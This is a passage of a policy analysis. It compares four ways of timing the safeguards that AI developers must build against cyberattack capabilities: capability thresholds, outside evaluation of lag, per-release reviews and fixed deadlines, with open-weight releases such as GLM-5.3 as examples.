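| Remedy | What triggers action | Result for GLM-5.3 | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute thresholds | The follower's own test results | Triggers before launch, if Z.ai tests for attack development | Depends on good tests and honest testers |
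| Outside measurement of lag | Results from a body such as CAISI | First result came 20 days after the weights | Testers need the model before its release |
| A review at each release | Any new model or update | Triggers by August 14 at the latest | Leaves little time unless the developer also delays |
| A fixed deadline | A leader crossing the threshold | A three-month deadline falls on July 7, 38 days before launch | Burdens developers who are years behind |

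**Absolute thresholds** are the strongest of the four because they don't depend on L. The follower tests each model before release and holds back any that crosses the threshold until the safeguards are ready. If the safeguards take a long time to build, the release is delayed, but the public is not exposed. The delay can set the developer back considerably. If Z.ai had needed 114 days from the launch of GLM-5.3 to build safeguards, its weights would have come out on December 6 instead of August 28, and Moonshot's stronger K3.1 Pro would have overtaken it by then.

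The threshold works only if the test behind it is accurate. Even AISI probably underestimates the capabilities of open-weight models slightly. A small developer with fewer experts would probably underestimate its models by more, so it should set its warning level well below the real danger level. METR's template for pre-frontier developers takes a similar approach.

Outside measurement deals with the problem of developers judging themselves, but it has not always been fast. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the weights became public. Remler wants the US Department of Commerce to publish an assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release, and complains that by June it had published only three,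 weeks or months late.

Getting test results within 72 hours of a release would be a great improvement for defenders, who need to know what they face, but with open weights it would still be too late to affect the release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, long enough for a test like the one on K3, and waiting for a published result would have made the delay more useful. American policy doesn't currently encourage this. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

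Measuring a developer's lag is also less useful than measuring how dangerous its models are. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by about four months, while Barry estimated six to seven. A rule with a five-month cutoff would have treated Z.ai as close to the frontier on CAISI's estimate and behind it on Barry's. There is much less disagreement between the evaluators about what matters for safety, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

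**Reviews triggered by each release** bring R close to zero, so with a six-month lag and a two-month margin, a follower's build time can be anything under four months. All three estimates of B are short enough. With a four-month lag, which is closer to what happened with GLM-5.3, the build time has to be under two months, and SemiAnalysis's estimate is too long.

These reviews would have to cover the leaders' releases, because the follower's lag is measured from them, and the follower's own releases, to catch jumps like Muse Spark. They must also cover updates to existing models. A rule that applied only to newly pre-trained models would have missed GLM-5.3, which was an update, and a rule that counted only updates above some amount of computing power might have missed it too.

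A fixed deadline would make safeguards due a set number of months after any leader crosses a threshold, regardless of how far behind the follower is. This avoids reviews and arguments about the follower's position, but someone has to choose the number of months. Three months after Mythos Preview would have been July 7, in time for GLM-5.3. Six months would have been October 7, almost six weeks after Z.ai released the weights. The deadline has to be shorter than the shortest plausible lag and longer than the time needed to build the safeguards, and for cyber capability those two periods may be very close.

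Someone also has to declare that a leader has crossed the threshold, which is hard when the leader keeps its model private. SemiAnalysis thinks Mythos Preview finished training about seven weeks before Anthropic announced it. If a leader announced nothing, followers would have no start date for their deadline. And a developer more than a year behind would have to build protection against a skill that its models don't have, which lighter rules were supposed to avoid. Applying the deadline only to developers whose models pass an inexpensive preliminary test would solve most of these problems, but the test would then serve as an absolute threshold.

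A reasonable arrangement would therefore test each model's absolute capabilities before every release, including updates, and have outsiders repeat the test before any weights are released. Developers would start building safeguards when a leader makes a breakthrough, and their lag would help them decide how urgent the work is. Small developers would still get lighter rules, because most of their models would fall below the capability threshold on the first test and need nothing more.

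Open-weight models remain the hardest case. AISI thinks several methods could reduce the risk, especially in combination, but that none guarantees safety. Until one does, a developer whose open-weight model crosses a threshold has to decide whether to release the weights at all and, if so, how much time defenders need first, because taking longer over its safeguards can't solve the problem.
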